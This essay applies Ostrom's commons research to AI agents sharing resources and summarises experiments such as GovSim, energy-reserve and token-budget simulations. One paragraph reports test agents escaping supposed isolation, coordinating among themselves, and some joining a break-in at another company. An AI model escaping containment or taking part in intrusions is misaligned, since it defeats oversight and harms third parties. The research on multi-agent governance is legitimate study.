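# How Self-Governing Arrangements Among AI Agents Could Fail

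## What is a self-governing arrangement, and what would one among AI agents look like?

A self-governing arrangement is a set of rules for a shared resource that its users make, monitor and enforce themselves. The Swiss mountain village of Törbel, which Ostrom (1990) describes in *Governing the Commons*, has had one for more than five centuries. In 1483 its residents signed articles on the use of their common pasture, forests and waste land. A regulation of 1517 barred any citizen from sending more cows up to the summer pasture than he could feed over the winter. A village official fined those who sent too many and kept half of each fine. When the anthropologist Robert Netting studied Törbel in the 1970s, the rule was still in force. AI agents, which are programs that pursue a task for a person or organisation and choose their own steps, now draw on shared resources too, and whether they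 could run a similar arrangement depends on what made Törbel's work.

The pasture is a common-pool resource. *Revisiting the Commons* (Ostrom, Burger and colleagues, 1999) defines this as a resource where keeping people out is costly and whatever one user takes leaves less for the rest. It can be natural, like fish stocks or groundwater, or built, like an irrigation canal. The term applies no matter who owns the resource. Under open access, anyone may take from it and no rule limits how much. In a governed commons, a group holds the rights, keeps outsiders out and limits what its own members take. A member is any person or AI agent entitled to draw on the resource. The group has to limit its members as well as exclude outsiders, because a closed group can still strip a pasture if its members take what they like. Limits without exclusion also cause problems. In the north Pacific halibut fishery,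 catch limits protected the fish for decades, but anyone could join in, so boats raced each other for the catch, which wasted money and put the fishers in danger.

Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, imagined a herdsman deciding whether to add one more animal to a pasture open to all. The herdsman keeps the whole gain from the animal but shares the damage from overgrazing with everyone else, so among five equal herdsmen he bears a fifth of it. He gains by adding the animal, and then by adding another, and every other herdsman reasons the same way. Hardin concluded that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all," even if nobody is foolish or malicious. He saw socialism and private property as the only ways out, and many scholars and policy-makers later used his argument to justify central government control of common-pool resources in general.

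Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist, replied that such tragedies do happen but are avoidable. In her view, Hardin's herdsmen are stuck only because he gave them no way to talk, make rules or hold each other to them, all of which people have done for thousands of years. Ostrom and colleagues cite the example of the grasslands where Russia, China and Mongolia meet. Mongolia let its herders keep their traditional group property and move between seasonal pastures. Russia imposed state collectives, as did China, which later divided the land among households. About three-quarters of the Russian pasture had degraded, compared with more than a third of the Chinese and a tenth of the Mongolian. The three countries differ in much besides property rights, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that only a state or a private owner can save a pasture.

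### Ostrom's eight design principles

Ostrom compared mountain commons in Switzerland and Japan with irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines, all of them long-lived. Their detailed rules had little in common, but she found that they shared eight broader features. She called these design principles and thought they helped explain why the arrangements lasted.

1. The boundaries are clear, both of the resource and of the group that may use it. An outsider who bought land in Törbel got no right to the common pasture with it.
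2. Rules about taking and contributing fit local conditions. Irrigators at Alicante in Spain have a storage dam, know how much water it holds, and auction the water on Sunday mornings. Nearby districts without storage hand out water in turns.
3. Most people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them. All citizens of Törbel vote on the village statutes.
4. The monitors, who check the resource and what each member takes, are users themselves or answer to the users. Where farmers take water in turns, the next farmer in line waits nearby and makes sure that the one before him stops on time.
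5. Sanctions, meaning costs that members impose on a rule-breaker, start small and grow. The *zanjeras*, irrigation associations in the northern Philippines, fine members who miss a work day, and their by-laws usually allow them to suspend or expel an offender and confiscate the land.
6. Members can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and close to home. Spanish irrigators have had water courts of their own for centuries.
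7. Outside authorities do not contest the users' right to make rules. In many coastal waters fishers decide among themselves who may fish and with what gear, and they can enforce this as long as officials accept it.
8. Larger systems work in layers. Nine *zanjeras* on the Bacarra-Vintar River each run their own affairs, and together they rebuild the brush dam that feeds them, which in some years the river destroys three or four times.

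Ostrom called the list speculative and did not claim that an arrangement needs all eight to survive. She also picked her cases because they had lasted, and many other human commons failed.

Two of Ostrom's observations bear directly on AI agents. No outside authority had enough presence in any of these places to enforce the rules from day to day. The fines were also low, rarely more than a small fraction of what a cheat stood to gain, even though stealing water in a dry season could save a whole crop. Most people complied anyway. Ostrom attributes this to a conditional promise each member makes to follow the rules, except in emergencies, as long as most of the others do. Watching the neighbours is then worthwhile even when nobody is cheating, because the watcher learns that others are following the rules too.

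### What AI agents already share

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) describes test versions of four settings where agents working for different people meet. In the first, four to sixteen researchers each have an agent that runs jobs overnight, and the agents share one budget of tokens, the units of text AI companies use to measure model usage. In one scenario, four users' jobs need 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million. The second setting is a fully booked clinic, where the agents of 17 to 52 callers handle urgent requests that can succeed only if a routine appointment is moved. In the third, four developers' agents compete for one or two test servers, which must check every code change before a release. In the fourth, groups of up to sixteen people leave a joint food order or holiday booking to their assistants.

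The position paper *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* (Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues, 2026) lists open-source codebases, public databases and computing power as resources that agents already compete for outside the laboratory, and calls them "artificial commons". Network bandwidth is another, because one agent's traffic slows the others once a connection is full. Such systems are already under strain. GitHub, the site where much of the world's software is written, went down for more than three hours on 17 August 2026. *GitHub outage disrupts developers worldwide in latest setback for Microsoft coding platform* (Bishop, 2026) described the outage as the latest reliability problem at a platform where demand from AI coding tools had grown beyond what it had planned for.

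A token budget inside one firm is arguably not a common-pool resource in the strict sense, because the firm can easily keep agents out. It can revoke an agent's access in seconds, or split the budget into individual quotas and leave no commons to govern, though quotas waste whatever their holders don't use. The same argument is weaker for public code and public databases, which exist so that strangers can use them.

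"Without human enforcement" means that no person checks and punishes in time to make a difference. Each agent still has an operator, the person or organisation that runs it and answers for it. In the token-budget scenarios of Paliskara and colleagues, the best possible plan starts every job within the first 25 minutes and then lets it run for 900. The choices that decide who gets what therefore fall in the first half-hour of the night, and a researcher who looks in the morning finds the budget spent. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) argues more generally that present institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough, and that where agents win on speed or cost, some institutions will become agent-only. Ostrom's villages had no outside enforcer in daily life either, so the villagers policed each other, as the agents would have to.

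It also matters whose arrangement it is. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of trading programs on financial exchanges. These programs interact on a huge scale and under strict rules, but they carry out strategies that their firms wrote, so any society there is a society of firms. According to Lee and colleagues, agents form a society of their own only if each has goals it can pursue against the others, all live under shared rules, they decide for themselves, and many of them interact over a long time. They find no existing system that meets all these conditions.

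An arrangement that AI agents make and enforce for themselves is still mostly a prospect, but something like the beginnings of one came about by accident. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) recounts how, in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI was testing in supposed isolation found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, divided up the work and developed conventions that nobody had given them. About 700 of them went on to take part in a break-in at another company.

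### The harvest model

Most experiments on whether agents can sustain a resource use a simple harvest model. Play goes in rounds, and one rule gives the stock with which the next round begins:

next stock = min(capacity, 2 × what is left)

Whatever the members leave behind doubles, up to the resource's capacity. For example, five members might fish a lake with a capacity of 100.

| Round | Stock at start | Taken | Left | Next stock |
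|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five take 10 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| One takes 40, four take 10 | 100 | 80 | 20 | 40 |
| The round after: the same four take 10 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

If each of the five members takes ten, the lake refills to 100 every round, and this can go on forever. Ten is the most they can each take, because a total above 50 leaves too little to double back to 100. If one member takes 40 instead, the next round starts with a stock of only 40, and the other four can empty the lake without breaking the rule, by taking their usual ten each. At that stock, the five could take only four each without shrinking it further. To survive such a shock, the group has to notice it and change its rule before the next round.

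The stock can recover if the members catch less for two rounds. If all five take nothing for one round, the stock climbs from 40 to 80. They can then take 30 in total, leave 50, and start the next round with a full lake. Over those two rounds they catch 30 instead of the usual 100, so one member's extra catch of 30 has led to a loss of 70 for the group, which expelling the offender does not recover.

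A member who takes forty at once gets as much as he would from four rounds at ten each. He loses by this if he expects to fish for many years, but gains if he will be gone within three rounds. The number of members matters as much as their greed. If a sixth member joins and everyone takes no more than the usual ten, the stock still falls from 100 to 80, then to 40, then to nothing.

The harvest model suits fish and forests better than it suits most of what AI agents share now. A token budget refills on schedule however much the agents used, and a server that turns requests away one minute has its full capacity back the next. If agents overuse these resources, the group loses a night's work but the resource stays intact. The model's assumption of doubling is more accurate for things that heavy use can wear out, such as volunteers' willingness to review other people's code. Results from the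 model are therefore better evidence about whether agents can show restraint and adjust their rules than about what will happen to a given cluster of servers.

### Four assumptions behind human institutions

Törnberg argues against treating Ostrom's principles as a ready-made design for groups of agents. Human institutions rely on lasting identities, reputations and reciprocity, whereas an operator can copy, replace or reconfigure an agent, and agents may respond to incentives in unfamiliar ways. Törnberg therefore treats principles drawn from human cases as hypotheses to test. The article reports no experiments, but it proposes running the same population of agents under different rules and comparing the results, which researchers cannot do with villages. Törnberg also runs a possible test site, MoltJournal, a scientific journal for AI agents designed so that operators earn the right to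 submit papers by reviewing others. Törnberg warns that credits for reviewing could encourage shallow reviews or collusion.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues arrive at a similar view from AI safety research. Present methods train a model to respond well to people, but this leaves open how a group of such models will treat a shared budget. Agents that each behave acceptably can still do harm together. They argue that researchers should evaluate the "model-in-institution", which is the model together with the group's rules, make-up, enforcement and means of repair after a breach. They concentrate on sanctions, because sanctions give rules consequences, and ask what makes a sanction intelligible, legitimate, proportionate and reversible. They do not recommend more punishment. This paper is also a research agenda and rests on argument.

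Comparing the two papers with Ostrom's cases points to four things that a village could take for granted. If one of them prevented a failure in the village, agents that lack it should run into that failure.

The most obvious thing AI agents lack is a lasting identity. The farmers in Ostrom's cases worked the same plots beside the same people year after year, and expected their grandchildren to inherit. Some villages even controlled how many members they had. In Japan, where rights to the common land were assigned by household, a household needed the village's permission to split in two. An AI agent that has cheated can return within minutes under a new name, or as ten copies, and its bad reputation stays with the old name. Törnberg proposes holding operators accountable, backed by records of what each agent did and which model it ran on. That would restore a lasting identity, but it would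 also bring people back into an arrangement that was supposed to run without them.

A villager also has something to lose. Low fines worked because the fine was the smallest part of the penalty. A family that broke the rules could also lose the good name it needed in every other dealing, and eventually its land. An agent has no land and no neighbours. Any loss falls on its operator, who may not hear of it or may not care about one agent among thousands. Designers could give agents a deposit to forfeit or a score to protect. We don't yet know whether agents would then behave like farmers with a harvest at stake, but experiments can answer that.

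The third assumption, independent judgement, is not on Ostrom's list, but her account depends on it. She attributes the durability of these institutions partly to overlapping checks. Members watch the guards as well as each other, so when one check misses a breach, another catches it. This works only if the checks do not all fail at once, and agents built on the same model may well fail together. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 agents one job each and a choice between two servers, one with room for six jobs a round and the other for two. The agents could not talk to each other, but all saw the same traffic report. All 16 chose the larger server. The ten that did not fit all switched to the smaller one, and the eight still waiting then all went back to the larger one. All twelve groups followed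 this sequence, and jobs finished sooner when the researchers hid the report.

People can also all act alike. During the depression of the 1930s, almost everyone in one Japanese village secretly broke the rules on cutting wood. But they did so out of need and tried to spare the forest, which survived. Some of the independence that agents lack may be easy to supply. In a later experiment by Ezaki and colleagues, each agent was given a different number, with no instruction about what to do with it. Agents running two of the models then spread their requests across the servers and got more jobs done.

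The last difference is speed. At Törbel, the villagers counted the animals as they went up to the alp once a year, and the association met annually to review its rules. In the worked example above, two rounds were enough to destroy the stock. On an alp, that would take two summers, with a general meeting in between, whereas among agents it could take a few seconds. Speed can help enforcement as well as cheating, since agents could check every withdrawal as it happens, which no water guard could do. The danger lies in arrangements where agents can draw on the resource at machine speed but only a person can stop them.

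## How often, and why, have human commons institutions failed?

Nobody knows what share of human commons arrangements fail, because nobody has a complete list of those people have tried. Researchers have only collections of cases, many of them failures. In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom compared fourteen entries and classed six as robust, three as fragile and five as failures. Baggio, Barnett and colleagues counted 30 failures among 69 cases in *Explaining success and failure in the commons* (2016). According to an editorial in *Environmental Conservation*, *Reflecting on the next generation of models for community-based natural resources management* (2010), many community schemes had succeeded and about as many apparently had not. These findings depend on which cases scholars chose to write about, so they don't give a failure rate. The collections are more useful for seeing what the failed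 arrangements lacked.

### What Ostrom's failures lacked

The six robust entries had all eight design principles, except that the one on layers of organisation did not apply to two of the mountain commons. None of the failures had more than three. Ostrom called a case fragile if it worked for the time being but lacked something she thought it would need to last.

| Case | Principles clearly present | Principles weakly present | Verdict |
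|---|---|---|---|
| Port Lameron, Canada (fishery) | Boundaries, fitting rules, monitoring, sanctions, dispute settlement | Say in the rules | Fragile |
| Gal Oya, Sri Lanka (irrigation) | Boundaries, fitting rules, say in the rules, monitoring, layers | Dispute settlement, official recognition | Fragile |
| Alanya, Turkey (fishery) | Fitting rules, monitoring, sanctions | Say in the rules, dispute settlement, official recognition | Fragile |
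| Mawelle, Sri Lanka (fishery) | Fitting rules, monitoring, sanctions | None | Failed |
| Mojave, California (groundwater) | Say in the rules, dispute settlement, official recognition | None | Failed |
| Los Angeles basins before reform (groundwater) | Dispute settlement, official recognition | None | Failed |
| Kirindi Oya, Sri Lanka (irrigation) | Boundaries | None | Failed |
| Bodrum and Bay of Izmir, Turkey (fisheries) | None | Official recognition | Failed |

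This evidence is weaker than it looks. Ostrom derived the principles from five of the robust entries, so those five were bound to fit. The fragile cases don't test the principles either, because she classed them as fragile partly for lacking some of them. The only remaining tests are the five failures and the Los Angeles basins. The basins appear twice, as a failure with two of the principles and, after the water users reorganised, as a robust case with all eight.

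A commons institution sometimes survives when one supporting condition is missing. The irrigators at Alicante, the Spanish irrigation system that auctions its water, had no official recognition of their right to organise from 1739 to 1840 and again from 1930 to 1950, but their arrangement lasted through both periods.

### Three Turkish fisheries

Ostrom's closest comparison is between three inshore fisheries in Turkey, all under the same national law. Fishers needed a licence, but the law did not limit how many the state could issue. Trawlers had to stay out of bays and at least three miles offshore. The ministry responsible for these rules employed nobody to enforce them and relied on the coast guard and the police.

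At Alanya, about a hundred fishers developed a rota by trial and error. Each September they list the eligible fishers and the named fishing spots, which lie far enough apart that one net does not block the next. They draw lots for starting spots. Every boat then moves one spot east each day until January, and one spot west each day after that. Everyone gets a turn at the best spots, and a fisher whose turn has come arrives early to defend the spot.

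Bodrum also had a successful fishery until the 1970s. The government then encouraged some fishers to build larger trawlers and rarely enforced the three-mile limit. The first trawlers did well and attracted others, until the whole fleet earned less than it spent on fishing. Tourism brought charter boats and part-timers. By 1983 about 400 fishers worked there, in six groups with different interests, and the local cooperative that had tried to mediate between them no longer existed.

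The Bay of Izmir had 1,800 fishers and a city of more than a million people to buy their catch. The fishers had no rules for sharing out the fish or limiting the number of boats. They had split into groups, each in conflict with at least one other, and the cooperatives represented separate groups. Trawlers were not the problem there, because the coast guard patrolled the harbour.

Weak enforcement by the state cannot explain the difference on its own. Alanya's fishers made their rota under the same neglectful government, and Izmir failed even though the coast guard did its job. Ostrom puts more weight on the size of the two failed groups and their divisions. Limiting one kind of gear helps the fishers who use another, so it was hard to find a rule that would burden everyone about equally. With only three fisheries to compare, we can't tell whether size or division mattered more.

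Bodrum's fishery counts as a failure even though its total catch stayed about the same, because each boat had to work much harder for its share and the profit went into fuel and equipment.

The Alanya fishery may not be safe either. Its rota sets where each boat fishes, but nothing limits the number of boats. Mawelle had a rota too, and its fishers rarely quarrelled over whose turn it was, but they lost their profits once there were too many nets. In Ostrom's table, the two fisheries clearly meet the same three design principles. Alanya's main protection was that few newcomers wanted to fish there.

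### Later tests of the principles

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, collected 91 studies published after Ostrom's book. They took 77 cases from the most detailed studies, mostly of forests, fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems. For each case they recorded whether the community had managed its resource successfully over the long term or had clearly failed, and which of Ostrom's principles it followed. They left a blank where the original author was unclear. They split three of the principles in two, making eleven features. Their counts show how many cases failed with each feature and without it.

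| Feature | Failures among cases with it | Failures among cases without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clear membership | 8 of 39 | 22 of 24 |
| Clear limits to the resource | 9 of 31 | 7 of 11 |
| Rules that fit local conditions | 5 of 25 | 5 of 5 |
| Benefits in line with contributions | 1 of 12 | 9 of 10 |
| Users can change the rules | 7 of 27 | 16 of 22 |
| Monitors | 10 of 42 | 18 of 21 |
| Monitors who are users or answer to them | 1 of 28 | 8 of 10 |
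| Sanctions that start small and grow | 7 of 20 | 12 of 16 |
| Cheap local dispute settlement | 8 of 34 | 6 of 8 |
| Officials accept the users' right to organise | 13 of 41 | 7 of 10 |
| Layers of organisation | 13 of 40 | 7 of 11 |

For every feature, arrangements that lacked it failed more often than those that had it, and chance could fairly easily explain the difference only for layers of organisation. Almost a quarter of the arrangements with monitors failed, but only one of the 28 whose monitors were users or answered to users did. Each row covers a different set of cases, though, and the row on benefits and contributions covers only 22.

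These counts do not show that the features caused the success. The condition of a resource may also affect which features a group adopts, as when Indian villagers hired forest guards because their forest was already in poor condition. In addition, 60 of the 91 studies set out to assess Ostrom's principles, so the researchers knew which features to look for and may have looked harder for monitors in a thriving fishery than in a ruined one.

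Baggio and colleagues asked whether the principles work in combination. They recoded 69 of the same cases with a stricter definition of success, which required that the resource had not deteriorated and that its users had no serious conflict or distrust. Successful cases had an average of 8.7 of the eleven features, while failures had 4.3. Among irrigation systems, 30% of those with fewer than six features succeeded, compared with 86% of those with more than nine. The corresponding figures were 20% and 83% for forests, and 0% and 100% for fisheries.

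They then used qualitative comparative analysis, which treats each case as a list of yes-or-no conditions and identifies which combinations go with a given outcome. Only 27 cases had information on all eleven features. Several combinations led to success, and no single feature was enough. The failures mostly lacked the same four features: rules that fit local conditions, benefits in line with contributions, accountable monitors, and graduated sanctions. To include the other 42 cases, the researchers reran the analysis twice, first treating every unreported feature as absent and then as present. The results changed enough that they warned against relying on any particular combination.

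Eleven yes-or-no features can combine in 2,048 ways, so 27 cases provide little evidence about which combination is best. Baggio and colleagues also took their cases from the earlier review by Cox and colleagues, so their study is more a check on that review's coding than new evidence. But it does support a broader finding, under a second definition of success, that failed arrangements tend to lack several features at once. If that holds for AI agents, a group that can check every withdrawal instantly could still fail because it lacks the other features.

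The missing features may also matter more for some resources than others. Baggio and colleagues found clear membership especially important for fisheries, where the resource moves, and monitoring more important for forests and irrigation. Their evidence on fisheries is limited, however. For 13 of the 20 fisheries, they could not establish whether anyone held the monitors accountable.

### What the case studies leave out

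Agrawal (2002), in *Common Resources and Institutional Sustainability*, raised a more basic objection. The field had shown that communities can manage shared resources, but mainly through hundreds of separate case studies of success, each with its own explanation for the success. One of the more systematic books, Robert Wade's study of irrigation in 31 South Indian villages, listed 14 conditions for success. Across the field, Agrawal counted perhaps 35 factors that various authors considered critical. No collection has nearly enough cases to separate the effects of 35 factors, many of which occur together.

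Agrawal also thought that researchers had concentrated on rules and neglected the setting. The same rule can work in one place and fail in another because of differences in the resource, the users or the wider economy. Researchers who leave these out may credit the rule with the setting's effect. The later reviews address part of this criticism because they include many failures, but they don't show whether a missing feature caused a failure or something else caused both.

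Surviving institutions are also over-represented. Historians can read Törbel's articles of 1483 because the village kept them and went on using its pasture. A group that ruined its pasture in three summers would probably have left nothing to study. This bias hides failures and can mislead us about their causes. If many of the lost groups also had monitors and small fines, those features protect an arrangement less than the surviving cases suggest.

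Success may also be temporary. The review by Cox and colleagues treats some communities as two separate cases because they had managed their resource well in the past but later struggled. A researcher who visited only in the good years would have recorded a success.

### Arrangements that never formed

Most of the failures in Ostrom's comparison are groups that never agreed on a full set of working rules. The fishers at Izmir had no arrangement, and those at Mawelle had one for taking turns but none that kept the number of nets down. This limits the comparison, because the failure of a group that never had monitors is not evidence of what happens when a working arrangement loses them.

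This kind of failure is probably common. Acheson (2011), in *Ostrom for anthropologists*, argues that so many fish stocks are dangerously overfished because most fisheries have largely lacked the conditions people need to make rules. Drawing on Ostrom's work, he says groups are likely to succeed when they are small and their members are similar, trust each other, depend on the resource, and will give up some of today's catch for a larger one later. Ostrom accepted that Hardin's account fits some fisheries, such as those for Pacific sardine and Antarctic blue whale, which collapsed.

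AI agents meet only some of the conditions for making rules. They can exchange messages very easily, which Hardin's herdsmen could not, but an agent that exists for one night's work has little reason to give up anything for a benefit next year.

Governments and private owners also fail to manage shared resources, for different reasons, so neither should automatically take over where users fail to organise. A government needs staff and local knowledge. At Bodrum, Turkey had a rule against trawlers close to shore but did not reliably enforce it. Private ownership runs into trouble when one owner's use harms the others, which Acheson gives as the main reason markets struggle with common-pool resources. For example, pumping from a privately owned well can lower the water under the neighbours' land. Acheson concludes that there is no general solution, and that rules have to suit the resource and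 the people who use it.

### How working arrangements collapse

Fewer cases show an arrangement that worked and then broke down, and in those the trouble often starts outside the group. Cox and colleagues cite new timber markets as a typical challenge for once-successful communities. New technology can do similar damage. Baggio and colleagues note that villages found it harder to watch over their fishing grounds as fishing fleets became more efficient and ranged further. But an outside shock does not always destroy an arrangement. The Japanese village whose people secretly broke its woodcutting rules during the depression kept its forest.

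Growth in the number of users is the best-supported explanation for collapse. In the review by Cox and colleagues, 22 of the 24 cases without clear membership failed. In the Bodrum and Mawelle fisheries, newcomers used up the profits even though the fish survived. Newcomers can also turn a shortage into a conflict. At Chilika Lake in India, people from outside the traditional fishing communities began to compete with them in the 1990s. The dispute became violent, and in 1999 four community members were shot.

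An arrangement can also fail because its rules no longer suit the people who have to follow them. Villagers near Dhulikhel in Nepal had traditionally gathered leaf litter as bedding for their animals and fallen twigs for firewood. The municipality then banned them from taking anything from the forest. The ban treated harmless gathering the same as felling a tree and ignored what the villagers needed. Few people obeyed, monitoring was ineffective, and the forest came under heavy pressure.

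Elsewhere the rules look sound but nobody applies them. Three communities in the Indian state of Maharashtra all had graduated penalties for misusing the forest, but only the one that enforced them strictly managed its forest successfully. This is a single comparison, but it shows a weakness in any study that counts rules, because a researcher who read only the by-laws would have given all three the same score. Written rules can also hide a takeover by powerful local people or outside officials.

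Governments have also broken up working arrangements, sometimes while trying to protect the resource. At Port Lameron in Nova Scotia, fishers had their own rules about who could use the inshore grounds, but the Canadian government wanted one policy for the whole east coast. Officials froze the number of herring-net licences without warning, although unlicensed local fishers used such nets to catch bait. After protests along the coast, officials let fishers obtain licences whether or not they meant to sell herring. In neighbouring Newfoundland, the number of registered fishers rose from 15,351 in 1974 to 35,080 in 1980, although by one estimate only 11,197 people were actually fishing. Port Lameron's rules were still in use when Ostrom wrote, but she expected them to decay if the policy continued.

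The damage went further in Nepal, where the government nationalised forests that villages had managed in common, saying it wanted to conserve them for the whole country. Villagers felt that the forests were no longer theirs and did not trust the state to look after them, so they began to take as much as they could. In 1978 the government began to encourage the return of forest land to the villages, and Ostrom reports that the early results for the forests were promising.

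## What happens when AI agents share a resource without agreed rules?

The fishers of Izmir never agreed on working rules, and most groups of AI agents also start without any. When researchers have given such groups a shared resource and each agent its own goal, the groups have usually wasted much of the resource. Sometimes the agents misjudge the long-run effect of what they take. In other experiments hardly any of them act, so a problem that one agent could have fixed continues all night. Sometimes they all make the same choice at the same moment.

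### GovSim, the first standard test

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation that later researchers have often reused. Five copies of one language model share a lake for 12 simulated months. The fish follow the harvest model, with a capacity of 100 tons. Each month every agent privately decides how much to catch. The simulation then reveals all five catches, and the agents can discuss them freely. They can promise to catch less, but nothing enforces those promises. If the stock falls below five tons, the fishery collapses for good. Two other versions, about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same arithmetic. The prompts explain how the resource works but avoid nudging the agents towards greed or restraint.

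Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, running each five times on every version of the simulation. The best, OpenAI's GPT-4o, kept the resource going for the full year in eight of its 15 runs (53.3%). Claude 3 Opus did so in seven and GPT-4 Turbo in six. Most of the models never did. The weakest emptied the resource in the first month, which gave each agent about 20 tons. If all five agents had taken ten tons a month, each would have ended the year with 120.

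Models have improved since then. *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* (van Erven et al., 2025) repeated the tests and found that models trained to reason step by step did better than general-purpose models of similar size, and that newer models depended less on being told exact limits. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) studied a fishery where agents could also write their own rules. Whole groups survived more often, but only while fish were plentiful. But better models have not removed the problem. In the experiments below, which used models from late 2025 and 2026, most groups still wasted a large part of what they shared.

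### Misjudging the long run

Piatti and colleagues also looked at why some groups survived and others failed. Groups that could talk overused the resource 21% less than groups that could not, and 62% of what the agents said was negotiation. Groups also tended to survive longer when their model scored higher at working out what other agents believed, a strong correlation of 0.83.

In another test, described in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), researchers added a sentence to the prompt when agents chose their catch, saying that the resource would shrink the next month if everyone took more than a stated amount. The sentence was based on universalization, a theory of moral thinking in which people consider what would happen if everybody did the same. Groups that saw it kept the resource going significantly longer. But the stated amount was the sustainable limit itself,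 so the agents didn't have to calculate it, and we can't tell how much of the gain came from the moral idea. Either way, the agents could hold back once they knew the consequences, which suggests that many of the failing groups had not worked them out.

GovSim's agents could talk, and their lake could support them all. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation without either advantage, in which four copies of one model each manage a home that produces and uses electricity. Each home has 7.25 kilowatt-hours to spare by day and needs 10 at night, which leaves it 2.75 short, so the four together need 11 a night from a shared reserve. Each agent is prompted to keep its own home supplied and warned that heavy use can reduce the reserve's future capacity for the whole group, but it is not asked to protect the reserve. The agents cannot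 talk or see what the others take.

The reserve holds 60 kilowatt-hours when its capacity is undamaged, and it renews itself by this rule:

renewal per round = r × stock × (1 − stock / 60)

The reserve renews fastest when it is half full, and more slowly as it falls below that level. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues varied only the renewal rate r. At the lowest rate in their main tests, 0.611, a half-full reserve regains about 9.2 kilowatt-hours a night, a reserve of 10 kilowatt-hours regains about 5.1, and an empty one regains nothing. Taking 11 kilowatt-hours a night therefore shrinks the reserve, which slows its renewal further. Early on, the homes could have stopped the decline by each using about half a kilowatt-hour less a night.

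Researchers ran ten groups each of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 with a shared electricity reserve that renewed more slowly than the agents' homes drew on it. Within 24 rounds, 29 of the 30 groups had run the reserve practically dry. The homes then had to buy electricity from the grid, more than 90% of it in the second half of the run, so the agents' early withdrawals mostly hurt their own homes later. When the reserve could renew as fast as the homes drew on it, the same models kept it healthy, so the prompt alone does not make them drain it.

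Selfishness does not fully explain the result either. The researchers calculated what purely selfish homes would do if they planned ahead. Homes that value each round at 95% of the one before it would preserve the reserve out of self-interest. Homes that value each round at 90% would drain the reserve, much as the models did. Electricity ten rounds away keeps 60% of its value at the higher rate and 35% at the lower one. The models behaved as if they were impatient, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues caution that poor planning, a weak grasp of how the reserve renews, or a failure to coordinate could each produce the same pattern.

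Asking the models to reason harder gives some indication of which it was. Gemini's average shortfall below the half-full level dropped from 46% to 10%, while GPT's and Grok's did not improve. Much of Gemini's trouble was therefore probably misjudgement that more thought could correct. The other two models either had a different problem or made misjudgements that more thinking did not correct.

Larger groups have a further difficulty. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked three models to describe a game strategy in plain words and then turn it into a short program. Programs take little computing power to run, so the researchers could test groups of up to 256. Half the prompts asked for a strategy that served the group and half for a selfish one. In their resource game, each player takes either a moderate share or twice as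 much. The resource recovers fully every round if everyone takes the moderate share, but is destroyed in one round if everyone takes double.

The researchers then simulated 512 users, each of whom could copy the model and instruction of another user who had earned more. When the players met in groups of four, 56% of users ended up with the group-minded instruction, and the population achieved 91% of the possible welfare. In groups of 64, only 19% did, and welfare fell to 15%. Willis and colleagues think the difference comes from how players happen to be grouped. Some groups of four consist entirely of cooperators, who do so well that others copy them. A group of 64 almost always includes some selfish players, who earn more than the cooperators around them.

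The short-sighted ones in this experiment are mainly the users, who copy whoever earned most last time and overlook what will happen once everyone has done so. But one model, Gemini, also produced flawed strategies. They worked well in groups of four but achieved only half the possible welfare in groups of 64, even when every member had the group-minded instruction. Players had only two possible moves and could not talk, so the percentages are weak evidence about any real system. The same pressure does exist in real systems, though. Willis and colleagues give the example of programs that collect training data for AI models, which accidentally knocked some small hosting sites offline while competing to download code from them.

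### Nobody acts

A group can also waste a shared resource when its members leave a problem for someone else to fix. The best evidence comes from four simulations of everyday working tools by Paliskara and colleagues: the token budget, clinic, test servers and group orders. They ran 77 scenarios, usually 20 times each, with up to five recent models, and compared three arrangements. In the first, a single agent, which they call a coordinator, serves all the users. In the second, each user has a separate agent and the agents can message each other. In the third, each user has a separate agent but the agents can't message each other.

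In the token-budget scenario mentioned earlier, each of the four researchers has told an agent how much the queued jobs matter.

| Jobs | Tokens needed | What the researcher says |
|---|---|---|
| 40 checks for a product launch | 72 million | An executive review on Monday depends on them |
| 10 runs for a scientific paper | 54 million | The later runs add less than the first few |
| 40 routine checks | 72 million | Drop as many as you need to |
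| A two-stage build | 90 million | Friday would be fine |

The budget is 100 million. A person who saw all four messages would quickly find a reasonable plan, such as running all the launch checks and five of the ten runs for the paper, which takes 99 million. But each agent starts with only its own user's message, and every job starts automatically. If no agent cancels or pauses anything, the budget runs out after about five hours by the scenario's figures, with each job only a third done.

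Many teams came close to that. Each figure below is the value of the finished work as a share of the best possible value, averaged over the token-budget scenarios.

| Model | One agent for everyone | Separate agents, with messages | Separate agents, no messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

The task was hard even for a single agent, which lost a third of the value with one model and two-thirds with the other. Dividing the work among separate agents eliminated more than half of the remaining value.

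Agents in bigger teams were less likely to act. With Sonnet 5, 66% of agents took some action in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, the share fell from 82% to 25%. In almost all runs with sixteen agents on GPT-5.6-terra, another OpenAI model, no agent did anything in the last third of the night. Paliskara and colleagues found that larger teams' lower scores were associated with fewer active agents, later starts and, above all, more tokens spent on jobs that never finished. They think that no agent took responsibility for deciding which jobs mattered most. Each agent may have had reason not to, since an agent that cancels its own user's jobs bears the whole loss while the others get the benefit.

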